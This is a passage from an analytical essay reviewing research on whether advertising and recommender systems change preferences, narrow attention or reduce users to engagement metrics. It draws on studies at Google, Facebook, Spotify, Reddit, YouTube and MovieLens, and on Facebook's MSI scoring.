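The researchers then built a model that predicts the long-term change from quality measures available within a short experiment. Each data point required its own study, usually about three months long, so they had very few and kept the model simple. It worked for changes in the number and selection of advertisements, but the effects of changes to their appearance were much harder to predict. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that the apparent learning is unlikely to come from some peculiarity of browsers that keep their cookies for months, because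 such a bias would probably not follow advertisement quality so reliably.

### Fewer advertisements on phones

In 2011 Google changed its auction to account for an advertisement's long-term effect on users, with more emphasis on whether they were satisfied after clicking. A hypothetical example shows why. A misleading advertisement might earn Google $0.02 today but lower a person's chance of clicking on each of the next 1,000 advertisements from 3.00% to 2.99%. At $0.50 per click, Google would lose $0.05 in later revenue, more than twice what it gained.

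The long-term effects were especially strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years. It phased in one reduction over ten weeks, adding a tenth of its traffic each week. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, the researchers report that click-through rates rose immediately in each group and then kept climbing as people learned that the remaining advertisements were better. They estimated that this response would be large enough to raise revenue in the long run.

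Such an estimate is plausible, because the advertisements Google removes may not bring in most of the clicks. If the removed half had supplied 20% of the clicks, the remaining half would need only 25% more clicks to make up the loss. But Gwern, who runs an independent website, objects that the researchers don't separate the parts of the "positive user response". People may have clicked more readily, searched more often or been less likely to leave, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

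The reduction wasn't a permanent limit either. Around August 2015, Search Engine Land's *The Early Impact Of Google Adding More Ads To Mobile SERPs* reported large increases in text ads on phones, partly because some searches now showed a third ad.

The learning that Google measured seems to concern trust in advertisements rather than taste in products. We would expect a change in taste to depend on which products people saw, but the change Google measured depended on whether the advertisements were relevant and led to decent pages. Nobody in these experiments ranked products before and after, so they can't rule out a change in taste. Part of what people learn may be where to look. In an eye-tracking study, *Text Advertising Blindness*, people missed information in text advertisements more often when these were on the right of the page than when they were at the top.

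Google's auction change also bears on Russell's argument, because it rewards the system for changing people so that they click more later. The profitable way to change them was to show fewer and better advertisements. PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift from CPC to user lifetime* describes a later model from Google's researchers that treats this as a reinforcement learning problem, in which each advertisement raises or lowers the user's future click rate. An incentive to influence people can therefore benefit them, at least where they can soon tell whether a click was worthwhile, as when they search for a plumber. The same incentive would do little to protect someone who buys a useless vitamin pill, because she may never find out that it is useless.

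### Advertisements as a comment on the buyer

People sometimes take an advertisement as evidence about themselves. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studied how people respond when they realise that an advertisement was targeted at them because of their online behaviour. Across four studies, people adjusted their view of themselves to match what the advertiser seemed to have inferred. For example, they felt more environmentally conscious after seeing a targeted advertisement for a "green" product.

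Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* reports that this effect depended on people knowing about the targeting. In one experiment, 188 college students first spent ten minutes on the internet so that an advertiser could plausibly have used their browsing history. Ads that were untargeted or aimed at a demographic group did not have the same effect.

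In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too*, the researchers explain the result by comparing a targeted advertisement to a label. They cite a classic study in which people who had just donated to charity were more likely to donate again if someone called them charitable. Similarly, a person who is shown the green product may conclude that she cares about the environment. This change in self-image affected both the intention to buy the product and other behaviour connected with the label. But the label had to fit what the person had already done, so the targeting had to be at least moderately accurate. For example, an advertisement for hunting rifles probably wouldn't turn a lifelong vegetarian into a hunter.

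This is better evidence that advertising creates wants than Google's experiments are, because people's idea of what they care about changed. It still isn't a preference shift in the strict sense, because the person has received what she takes to be information about her own character. The effect may also be rarer in an ordinary feed, where people scroll past most advertisements without wondering why they got them.

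Recognising the targeting can also put people off. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of Band-Aid advertisements from 1 to 9. The average rating was 6.99 when participants read that the advertisements were for a general audience, but 6.24 when they read that the advertisements targeted only Black consumers, with designs the company thought would appeal to them more. Advertisements that seemed unfair also tended to get fewer clicks and reduce people's intention to buy.

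### Matching the message to the personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether advertisements persuade people better when the message suits their personality. In field studies on Facebook, they compared matched and mismatched messages, using, for example, advertisements written for extroverts or introverts. They concluded that matching messages to personality is an effective way to persuade people.

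Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that Facebook's ordinary advertising system does not assign people to advertisements at random. It shows each advertisement to the people predicted to respond, and one person may see both versions of an advertisement. A difference in clicks might therefore come from the audience instead of the message.

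For example, suppose young people click on either of two equally good gym advertisements 3% of the time, and older people 1% of the time. If the system happens to deliver the first advertisement to an audience that is 80% young and the second to one that is 40% young, their click-through rates will be 2.6% and 1.8%. The first will look 44% better, although no individual is more likely to click on it than on the second.

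In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general. They argued that this was very unlikely to explain their own results, because each message did better with the personality it was meant for. An algorithm that only found a more responsive audience for one advertisement would make that advertisement look better with everyone. They also noted that the pattern appeared in several studies with different methods, and they encouraged other researchers to repeat the work with Facebook's newer testing tools.

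The reply answers the simplest form of the objection but not all of it. The system may still deliver each combination of message and audience differently. If a matched advertisement gets a few more clicks early on, the system may learn faster who responds to it, which could make a small advantage look large. In another letter, *Psychological targeting*, Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018) argued that the original findings counted against the claim that such targeting is highly effective.

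Newer testing tools have not removed the difficulty. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that a platform can randomly assign users to one advertisement or another and still choose which of those users see it, so the two audiences differ again. The researchers call this problem divergent delivery. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) therefore advises companies to keep using the tools to choose the advertisement that will perform best on the same platform, but not to assume that it performed best because of its content.

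It is therefore unclear how large an effect matching ads to people's personalities has. Even a large effect would not show that the ads made anyone want something new, because an ad worded to suit an extrovert could remind her of something she already meant to buy.

### Facebook with and without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no advertisements in the main feed to a random 0.5% of its users. It assigns people to this group when they join, so they have never seen advertisements there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this group to test whether advertisements make Facebook less valuable to its users.

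In spring 2022, researchers offered users in 13 countries money to deactivate their accounts for a month. Each person got a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, drawn at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100. Some of those who accepted would receive the money if they stayed away, which gave people a reason to answer truthfully. From 53,083 responses, the researchers estimated the amount at which half of each group would refuse.

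That amount was $31.95 for people without advertisements and $31.04 for people with them. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from $3.06 less with advertisements to $1.25 more. However, people with advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The advertisements may have sent them to other websites or replaced posts that would have held their attention for longer. Judged by time spent, advertisements would seem to make the service noticeably worse, but the monetary valuation suggests that the typical user hardly minds them or finds enough useful products to make up for the annoyance.

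The result has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. It applies to one person who stops seeing advertisements while everyone else continues, and is weak evidence about a world without them, where prices and products would also change. Only a small fraction of those who saw the invitation completed the survey. Four of the seven researchers were Meta employees, and a fifth had been one during the research. A person's valuation of Facebook also doesn't include what she thinks of the things she bought, so she could value the service at $31 and still regret her purchases.

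Researchers could use the same two groups to test directly whether advertising creates wants. They could describe a set of products fully to both groups and ask people to choose among them. If years of advertisements had changed tastes, the two groups should choose differently, although the difference might be small because people who see no advertisements on Facebook still see plenty elsewhere.

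Other experiments also suggest that the effect depends on the service. In the 2024 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise a later report by Sahni and Zhang of a search engine experiment, in which people who saw 17% fewer advertisements were less satisfied than people who saw more. On Pandora, an internet radio service, more audio advertisements reduced listening, and the reduction over 21 months was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have suggested. The results may differ because search advertisements can help people who want to find a shop, while audio advertisements interrupt what people are listening to.

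### Better and worse targeting

The Facebook study compared seeing advertisements with seeing none, so it couldn't show what targeting contributes. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension on their computers. The extension hid most advertisements for some users and, for others, replaced their advertisements with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Each treatment had its own control group.

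| Outcome | Most advertisements hidden | Advertisements replaced with other people's |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on advertisements | not comparable | down 0.25 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | up 6% over six weeks | down 13% in the long run |
| Payment people required to leave for four weeks | no detectable change | no detectable change |

People clicked less when the advertisements had not been chosen for them, so targeting finds advertisements that suit people better. This doesn't show that targeting created the interests it matched. A cyclist who is shown advertisements for baby clothes chosen for someone else will click less, whether she took up cycling because of an advertisement or learned it as a child.

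Facebook's system responded to the replacement by supplying somewhat less targeted advertisements. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that the platform assumes people's preferences for advertisements can change. The feedback loop is a simpler explanation, because the extension had distorted the clicks the system learns from. Its estimates of these people's tastes could therefore have become less accurate even if their tastes hadn't changed.

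Meta (2025) claims that American advertisers earn an average of $3.71 in revenue for each dollar they spend on its platforms, and $4.52 when they use its new AI tools. It says the figures rest on a large randomised trial. But they measure advertisers' revenue, so they do not show whether better targeting leads people to better purchases. An extra sale may go to someone who found exactly what she needed, someone who would otherwise have bought the same thing from a rival, or someone who will regret the purchase.

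### Who gets to see a job advertisement

Advertising can only inform the people it reaches, and the platform strongly influences who they are. An advertiser chooses a target audience, such as all adults in a city, and the auction then determines who within that audience sees the advertisement. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by Ali and colleagues, showed that this second step can skew the audience on Facebook even when the advertiser's targeting is highly inclusive. The researchers traced the skew to the advertiser's budget, the content of the advertisement, and Facebook's predictions of how relevant it would be to different groups.

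Suppose a warehouse bids $1 per click to advertise jobs to everyone in a city, and the model predicts a CTR of 3% for men and 2% for women. Showing the ad is then worth 3 cents per impression when the user is a man and 2 cents when the user is a woman. If a rival ad is worth 2.5 cents in every auction, the warehouse wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. Because of a modest difference in predicted clicks, only men see the ad, although 2% of women would have clicked on it.

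Prices can skew who sees an advertisement even if the predictions for men and women are equal. When other advertisers pay more to reach women, a warehouse advertising jobs on a small budget gets more impressions for its money by reaching men. Either effect can occur without data on anyone's sex, since past clicks and interests can differ between men and women. The loop can also preserve a mistaken prediction. If the model underestimates women's interest in warehouse work, the system will rarely show them the advertisement and will collect few of the clicks that would correct the error.

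This kind of skew harms people without changing what they want. A woman who would have applied for the job never learns about it, and her failure to apply looks the same as a lack of interest.

Rules about targeting cannot fully prevent skewed audiences. In a 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode, but its delivery system could still skew who saw them. In a 2022 settlement with the American Justice Department, Meta agreed to change the delivery of housing advertisements so that the people who see one more closely resemble its whole eligible audience in sex and estimated ethnicity. This may reduce clicks, because the system has to show the advertisement to people it predicts are less likely to respond.

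## Whether recommendations narrow what people attend to

Critics fear that recommender systems, by showing people more of what they already click on, might leave them with a smaller range of books, films, songs and opinions. This could happen even if their preferences stayed the same, because people can only pay attention to what reaches them. The claim is hard to test, partly because "narrowing" can refer to several quantities that don't always change together.

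### What "variety" can mean

Suppose three people each read a different book. A bookshop's website then recommends the same two bestsellers to all three, and the next month each person reads only those two. Individual variety has doubled, from one title to two, but the group as a whole now reads two different titles instead of three.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Titles read per person | 1 | 2 |
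| Different titles read by the group | 3 | 2 |
| Titles that any two readers have in common | 0 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient over the shop's five titles | 0.4 | 0.6 |

All three readers could truthfully say that the website had broadened their reading, while the first three books lost all their readers.

The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of how unequally sales are spread over products. If we line up the products from worst-selling to best-selling, and L(u) is the share of all sales that goes to the bottom fraction u, then

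G = 2 ∫₀¹ (u − L(u)) du

G is 0 if every product sells equally well and close to 1 if a few products take nearly all the sales. In the example, G rises because the number of unread titles, out of the shop's five, goes from two to three. If we counted only the titles that somebody read, G would be 0 both times.

What a system shows can also differ from what people consume. A video app may show a man clips on twenty topics while he watches only those about fishing. If the app dropped ten of the other topics, it would show him less variety, but his viewing would stay the same.

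The variety of topics a person reads about can also differ from the variety of viewpoints. Someone who reads ten articles about immigration, five from each side, gets two viewpoints on one topic, while someone who reads about ten topics in a single partisan newspaper gets one viewpoint on all of them.

Finally, counts of items don't measure how alike the items are. Ten detective novels and ten books on different subjects both count as ten titles, and the Gini coefficient doesn't reflect the difference either. To capture it, researchers need a measure of similarity, such as shared genres or tags.

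### Bestsellers and niche products

Many online shops use collaborative filters, which recommend what customers with similar histories bought or viewed. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) argued in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* that these filters favour popular products, because they have no basis for recommending something hardly anyone has bought.

Their simplest model has two products, A and B. Without recommendations, people choose A with probability p. The system always recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and people accept the recommendation with probability r. A's chance of selling is therefore p(1 − r) + r while it leads and p(1 − r) while it trails.

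For example, if p is 0.6 and r is 0.25, A's chance of being bought is 70% when it is ahead and 45% when it is behind, so either product can keep its lead indefinitely. If A stays ahead, sales end up more unequal than the original 60:40 split. If B happens to sell well early on, it can finish with 55% of sales, which is slightly more equal but leaves the less popular product permanently in front. When p is 0.9, A can't stay behind, and its share rises to about 93%. For most values of p and r, sales become more concentrated in the model.

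The researchers then simulated 50 customers choosing repeatedly among 50 products, with and without a collaborative filter. The standard filter raised the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.81 and lowered the average number of different products each customer bought from 1.67 to 1.47. With a second filter, which gave less weight to products popular with everyone, customers bought more different products, 1.83 on average, but the Gini coefficient still rose slightly, to 0.74. Customers were discovering products new to them but already bought by others, much like the three readers.

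The increase depended on recommendations making people more inclined to buy a product. When recommendations only made customers aware of products, the Gini coefficient rose by 1.4% with the standard filter and fell by 1.4% with the second. It also fell with the second filter when customers strongly preferred variety. A list of the five bestsellers concentrated sales more than either filter did, with a Gini coefficient of 0.85. A collaborative filter would therefore make a shop's sales more varied if it replaced a bestseller list, but less varied if it were added to a plain catalogue.

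### A field experiment in a Canadian shop

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the theory on 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, a random tenth of visitors saw a panel of products that similar customers had bought, and another tenth saw products that similar customers had viewed. The control group saw neither panel.

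The control group bought 10,910 different products and the group with purchase-based recommendations bought only 2,825, but the control group was more than six times as large, so comparing the raw counts would have been misleading. To adjust for size, the researchers compared each treated group with random samples of the control group.

Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales, and purchase-based ones did so more. The table compares the group shown purchase-based recommendations with the control group, using the retailer's detailed subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers.

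| Measure | No recommendations | Purchase-based recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases in the top subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Share of purchases in the top five subcategories | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Average number of other subcategories that customers combined with a top-five one | 36.2 | 51.8 |
| Purchases per buyer | 2.44 | 2.56 |

The third row suggests that people bought more kinds of product together, but in similar ways. For example, customers with recommendations bought films from more genres than the control group did, but the top genre's share was 11 percentage points higher.

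The evidence on individual variety is much weaker than the evidence on total sales. Across the whole shop, individuals' purchases showed no clear narrowing, and the direction of the effect varied between departments. Most buyers bought only one thing in the two weeks, so there was very little variety to measure. The researchers calculated each person's Gini coefficient over everything in the shop, so it was above 0.997 in every group and could hardly change.

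Niche products sold more with recommendations than without them, but popular products gained more. If a niche product's sales rise from 10 to 11 while a bestseller's rise from 100 to 130, the niche product falls from 9.1% to 7.8% of their combined sales. The niche product's maker is better off, even though sales have become more concentrated.

Because the retailer assigned visitors at random, the results can't be due to adventurous shoppers choosing to use recommendations. But the experiment probably didn't capture the full feedback loop, because the system learned from everyone's behaviour and about 77% of the people in the experiment saw no recommendations. If everyone had seen them for a year, the concentration might have compounded, or new products might have reduced it.

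### Films, and the people who follow recommendations

Researchers at the University of Minnesota studied MovieLens, the film site, over a much longer period. According to *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), the recommendations people received became slightly narrower over time. The films they rated also became more alike, but less so among people who followed the recommendations.

Nguyen (2014), the first author, explained the method in a blog post. The researchers used the tags users had given films to measure how similar the films were. They discarded each person's first 15 ratings and any from the next three months, partly because new users often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. "Followers" had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, while "ignorers" had never taken any. They then compared the groups' earliest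 and latest blocks.

Nguyen concluded that tastes narrow naturally and that recommenders can help people keep more variety. The first claim is plausible, since choices narrowed even among people who ignored the recommendations. The second doesn't follow from the data, because people chose whether to take recommendations.

Suppose that over several years, curious viewers go from watching eight genres to seven, and other viewers go from five to three, whatever the site recommends. If 80% of the people who follow recommendations are curious, but only 20% of those who ignore them are, the followers will lose 1.2 genres on average and the ignorers 1.8. The followers narrow less even though the recommendations had no effect. Comparing each group with its own past removes differences in where people started, but not differences in how their tastes would have changed anyway.

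Self-selection of this kind can also make recommenders look harmful. If people turn to recommendations when they are tired and want more of the same, their viewing will be narrower in those weeks, even if they would have picked similar films from an alphabetical list.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models why people might narrow their choices even without recommendations. A viewer who enjoyed one heist film has learned something about other heist films but very little about musicals, so another heist film is the safer choice. In the paper's simulations, recommendations weakened this tendency but made different users' choices more alike. The simulations agree with the MovieLens result, but they can't show that the users who followed recommendations were comparable to those who ignored them.

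*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a MovieLens experiment on exposure and beliefs that avoided self-selection by randomising films instead of people, varying the treatment of different films for the same person. A viewer's curiosity can't explain why she watches more of the recommended films, because she is equally curious about the others. The experiment shows that recommendations affect what people watch, but this effect can narrow or broaden their viewing. Recommending a horror film to someone who watches only horror makes her viewing less varied, while recommending a documentary makes it more varied.

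### Podcasts on Spotify

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz and colleagues (2020) measured engagement and variety in the same randomised experiment. Spotify recommended podcasts to one group based on the music each person had listened to, and recommended to the other group podcasts popular with people of similar age and background.

Personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29%. They reduced the variety of podcasts each person listened to by about 12%, but increased the variety across the whole group by about 6%. A list of popular shows might lead everyone to the same comedy, crime and news podcasts. Personal lists might instead give one listener three shows about music and another three about football, so each person hears a narrower range while the group as a whole hears a wider one.

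Different baselines may explain why this result seems to contradict the shopping experiment, where recommendations made total sales more concentrated. The retailer compared recommendations with none, while Spotify compared personal recommendations with a kind of popularity chart. Both effects on total variety were predicted by Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, where collaborative filters concentrated sales compared with no recommendations but spread them compared with a bestseller list. The results may also differ because someone who enjoys a football podcast may want another, while someone who has just bought a kettle rarely wants a second one.

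Holtz and colleagues also found signs that the recommendations affected what people played in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. People might have remembered the recommended shows and looked for them elsewhere, without any change in preference, or they might have acquired a taste for that kind of show. Listening records alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Engagement rose, but the variety of podcasts each person played fell, so a company that measured only engagement would have considered the change a success.

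### Political news on Reddit

A feed can narrow the viewpoints people see even within a single topic. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) studied Reddit's largest politics community, where people post and discuss news articles about American politics. He asked what users would see if the platform ranked articles for each person by how likely that person was to comment.

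Moehring needed to separate the effect of an article's position from that of its appeal, since appealing articles tend to rise up the page. He used Reddit's published code to reconstruct the scores that ordered the posts. When two posts have almost the same score, a tiny difference decides which one ranks higher, and the posts are probably alike in other respects. By comparing such pairs, he estimated that moving from second place to first increased new comments by 43.6%.

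He then combined this estimate with a model of which publishers each person tends to comment on, and calculated the effects of different rankings. Ranking by personal engagement would lead people to engage with a less politically varied set of publishers, more like those they had engaged with before. People who usually commented on articles from credible publishers would continue to do so, while those who favoured less credible publishers would see and comment on even more articles from those publishers.

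This design largely avoids self-selection, because it compares the same people under different rankings. But no one on Reddit used the personalised ranking, so the results depend on whether the model correctly predicts how people would have responded. Comments are also an odd measure of attention, since many people read without commenting, and some comment only on articles that annoy them.

Moehring also tested a personalised ranking that gave more weight to engagement with credible publishers. It raised those publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points and reduced total engagement by 2.0%. Ending personalisation would reduce engagement by about as much without noticeably improving the quality of what people engaged with. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users opt out of personalised recommendations. On these estimates, opting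 out would improve the quality of people's news less than changing how the ranking weights engagement would.

### Video feeds

People who watch many partisan videos on YouTube tend to get partisan recommendations, but they might have chosen the same videos anyway through searches, subscriptions or links. Researchers can use automated accounts to separate the effect of recommendations from that of people's own choices only if the accounts behave like real people, and many earlier accounts followed every recommendation.

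In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts then watched what the real users went on to watch, while others with the same histories chose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of partisan videos.

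This is fairly strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not the main reason these people watched so much partisan content. The paired accounts had identical histories, so differences between them can't reflect who chose to follow recommendations. However, the accounts couldn't be persuaded or bored by what they saw, so the experiment shows how viewers reach videos but not how the videos affect them. A less partisan selection also isn't necessarily more varied. For example, a feed that replaced political arguments with only cooking videos would be less partisan but very narrow.

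Short-video feeds choose almost everything their users see, and people can react only by watching or swiping. Recommendations should therefore be able to narrow people's attention more in these feeds than in a shop, where people can search the catalogue. The platform experiments from 2025 and 2026 described earlier mostly showed gains in viewing and retention, but a person who watches 9% more clips may be watching more kinds of clip or more of the same kind. A platform could test this by randomly varying how strongly the feed personalises and counting the topics each person is shown and the topics they watch to the end.

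### Why studies of filter bubbles disagree

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011, describing it as "a unique universe of information for each of us". By that definition, the three readers began in separate bubbles and the bestsellers brought them out. Stray and colleagues collected several later definitions, including one that counts any decline over time in the variety of a person's recommendations as a filter bubble. The MovieLens recommendations met that definition, even for people who ignored them.

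Some fear that recommendations will divide people until they have nothing in common, and others that everyone will end up with the same few hits. Reducing one danger can easily increase the other. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) treat a filter bubble as weak either when everyone consumes the same blockbusters or when each person consumes a wide range of genres. In their simulations, recommendations based on past consumption weakened the bubble, but only by pushing everyone towards blockbusters. The variety of each person's own choices hardly changed. The claim that recommendations reduce filter bubbles would be correct by their definition, but this result would probably surprise a reader who expected each person's choices to become more varied.

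The choice of baseline matters as much as the definition. Researchers can compare recommendations with no recommendations, with a popularity chart, or with the same person's behaviour a year earlier. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) shows how comparing people with their own earlier behaviour can reverse a conclusion. It simulates an online shop and a music service, using real data from each. At the end of the simulations, people who relied more on recommendations could appear to consume more variety than those who relied on them less. But when the researchers held reliance fixed and followed people over time, the gain in individual variety was temporary. For example, heavy users might end with nine genres and light users with eight, although both began with twelve.

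This weakens the reassuring findings on individual variety, most of which come from short experiments. It doesn't overturn them, because the simulated people follow rules that real people may not. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that experiments observe real behaviour, but usually for a short time and within limits set by platforms, while simulations can run for as long as researchers like but depend on their assumptions. The two-week experiment in the Canadian shop is good evidence about the initial effect of recommendations, but not about their effect after five years.

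Studies also measure political content in different ways, which adds to the confusion. Some report the average slant of a feed, which is the same for ten centrist videos as for five from the left and five from the right. Others count sources, which can miss a change in the kind of source. Gauthier and colleagues, for instance, found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and also cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half. A measure of slant alone could have detected the shift towards conservative posts but not the drop in posts from news organisations.

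Even a direct count of the opposing viewpoints people see can be misleading. Stray and colleagues cite research finding that people who used white supremacist websites were twice as likely as Yahoo! News users to look at the *New York Times* online in the same month. By a simple measure of exposure, visitors to white supremacist websites have unusually varied reading habits. But they may be monitoring a newspaper they despise, reading only the articles that suit them, or following links from hostile posts that tell them what to think of an article before they open it.

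## Whether users are reduced to engagement metrics

A feed could treat people badly even if it offered them plenty of variety and didn't change their tastes. People who complain that platforms reduce users to engagement metrics usually mean one of three things. They may mean that the software represents a person only through the actions it predicts, or that the company judges its work by counting those actions. Or they may be making the moral claim that a service wrongs people if it responds to what they do and ignores why they do it.

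### How a recommender represents a person

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe a recommender as an agent that repeatedly takes an action, such as showing a video, and gets a reward that depends on what the user does next. In their model, it picks the action a with the highest expected utility in the current state s:

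EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

An action's expected utility is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its worth to the system. If a click is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the expected utility of showing an item is its predicted click-through rate. Suppose a woman with headaches has a 6% chance of clicking on a sober medical article and an 8% chance of clicking on one about a miracle cure, so the system shows her the second article. She wants to know whether she should see a doctor, but the formula includes only the system's utility, not hers.

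The designers choose U and keep it fixed, while the system can learn P from data. More data about a person therefore improves the predictions without changing their purpose. Meta's GEM represents a person in far more detail than a click rate would, but it uses all that detail to predict what she will do.

Burr and colleagues list several ways in which such a system can earn its reward. It can offer people something they value, exploit a mental shortcut (such as by using social pressure to get them to share a story), deceive them with clickbait, or make them watch an advertisement before they can continue. If the reward is the same in each case, nothing in the objective favours the first method. The interaction is cooperative if the user's utility matches the system's, and becomes competitive to the extent that it doesn't.

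A partial picture of a person is not objectionable in itself. A library's loan records represent readers only by the books they borrow, but few readers feel belittled by this, because a good librarian doesn't think the purpose of a library is to maximise loans. The complaint that click prediction reduces users to engagement metrics therefore depends heavily on what the company takes those metrics to mean.

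### Judging the work by what people do

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, argue that designers of recommender systems have come to rely almost entirely on behaviour. Designers train their systems on clicks and views instead of ratings, and they test changes by measuring activity instead of asking people about their experience. They ignore what people say when it conflicts with what people do. Ekstrand and Willemsen point out that choosing to maximise sales or click-through rate is a value judgement about what a good recommendation is, even if nobody discusses it as one.

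A striking example comes from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. Netflix relied on whether people watched films, which could not distinguish between someone who was getting value from the service and someone who was addicted to it.

Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations when someone's behaviour differs from what she says she wants. She may not understand her own desires, in which case her behaviour is the better guide to them. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on it will make the change harder.

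They don't want designers to abandon behavioural data, and they cite Xavier Amatriain's judgement, from experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that it "almost always" works better than explicit ratings. They are interested in the remaining cases, such as eating better, saving energy or getting fewer "hate-reads" in a feed. One system they describe ranks energy-saving measures by difficulty, from turning off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests measures that suit a person's ability. It still needs data on what people have done, but uses it to help them reach a goal.

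### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led to conversations, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The company cited research suggesting that contact with people close to us is better for well-being than passively reading or watching.

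Facebook's new objective, meaningful social interactions (MSI), was a points system. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation drawing on leaked internal documents, reported that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5 points, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected.

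Leaving the multipliers aside, a holiday photograph that gets 40 likes and two long comments would earn 100 points, while a post insulting a politician that gets 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and eight long comments would earn 300. The formula treats a quarrel as a meaningful interaction because it gives points for comments, and people write long comments when they quarrel.

According to the Journal, Facebook's own researchers warned that the approach was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had become more negative in response. One party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts rose from half to 80%. The parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm, but their account agrees with what Immorlica and colleagues' model would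 predict for creators who compete for engagement.

A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it doesn't answer the narrower finding that the points rewarded anger. The documents also show that managers had a less idealistic motive for the 2018 change, which was to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares.

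Facebook revised the formula piece by piece. An angry emoji initially counted five times as much as a like, but its weight fell to four times in 2018 and to zero in September 2020, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021). The company's data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. When the weight went to zero, people saw less of this content and were as active as before. In 2020 Facebook also stopped boosting civic and health posts that it expected people to reshare widely. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this change to other subjects if it would materially reduce MSI (meaningful social interactions). In August 2021 the company said it would give predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts.

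The memo is the best evidence in this history for the claim that companies judge themselves by engagement. Facebook had introduced MSI to measure the quality of people's contact with each other, rather than engagement. Two years later, its managers were citing a fall in MSI as a reason not to fix a fault in the metric.

### When the score becomes the goal

*Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), names what may have happened there. In his account, value capture occurs when someone with rich or still unformed values enters a setting that presents a simplified version of them, often as a number, and lets that version take over their reasoning unchanged. He opens with a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because the step counts on their Fitbits showed that they hadn't walked enough.

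People can rely on a metric without undergoing value capture. Someone who wants to feel better in her body can set a daily step target and drop it after a few months if it hasn't helped. Nguyen doesn't count this as capture because she still judges the target by her fuller idea of health. In a subtler form of value capture, which he calls application capture, people go on describing their values as before but use the metric to judge whether they have lived up to them. For example, an academic may sincerely say that she cares about understanding but judge every article she writes by its citations.

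Nguyen applies the idea to groups as well as individuals, and Facebook's use of MSI looks like application capture. The company still said it valued meaningful contact, but it had come to define the term by a points total. Incentives may explain this instead. Nguyen discusses law schools that gave up their distinctive missions to climb a magazine's rankings. Their administrators may have kept their old values but responded to incentives, because a school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants. Facebook's managers may likewise have protected MSI because they thought the company's income depended on it.

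Users can also adopt a platform's metrics as their own goals. Nguyen describes a person who joins Twitter to meet people and have fun, but ends up caring more about likes, retweets and followers. This would be a preference shift in the strict sense if she once preferred a good conversation with three friends to 500 likes from strangers and now prefers the likes, while knowing the same facts about both. It would also reduce her to engagement metrics more literally than anything the ranking does, because she would be applying the metrics to herself.

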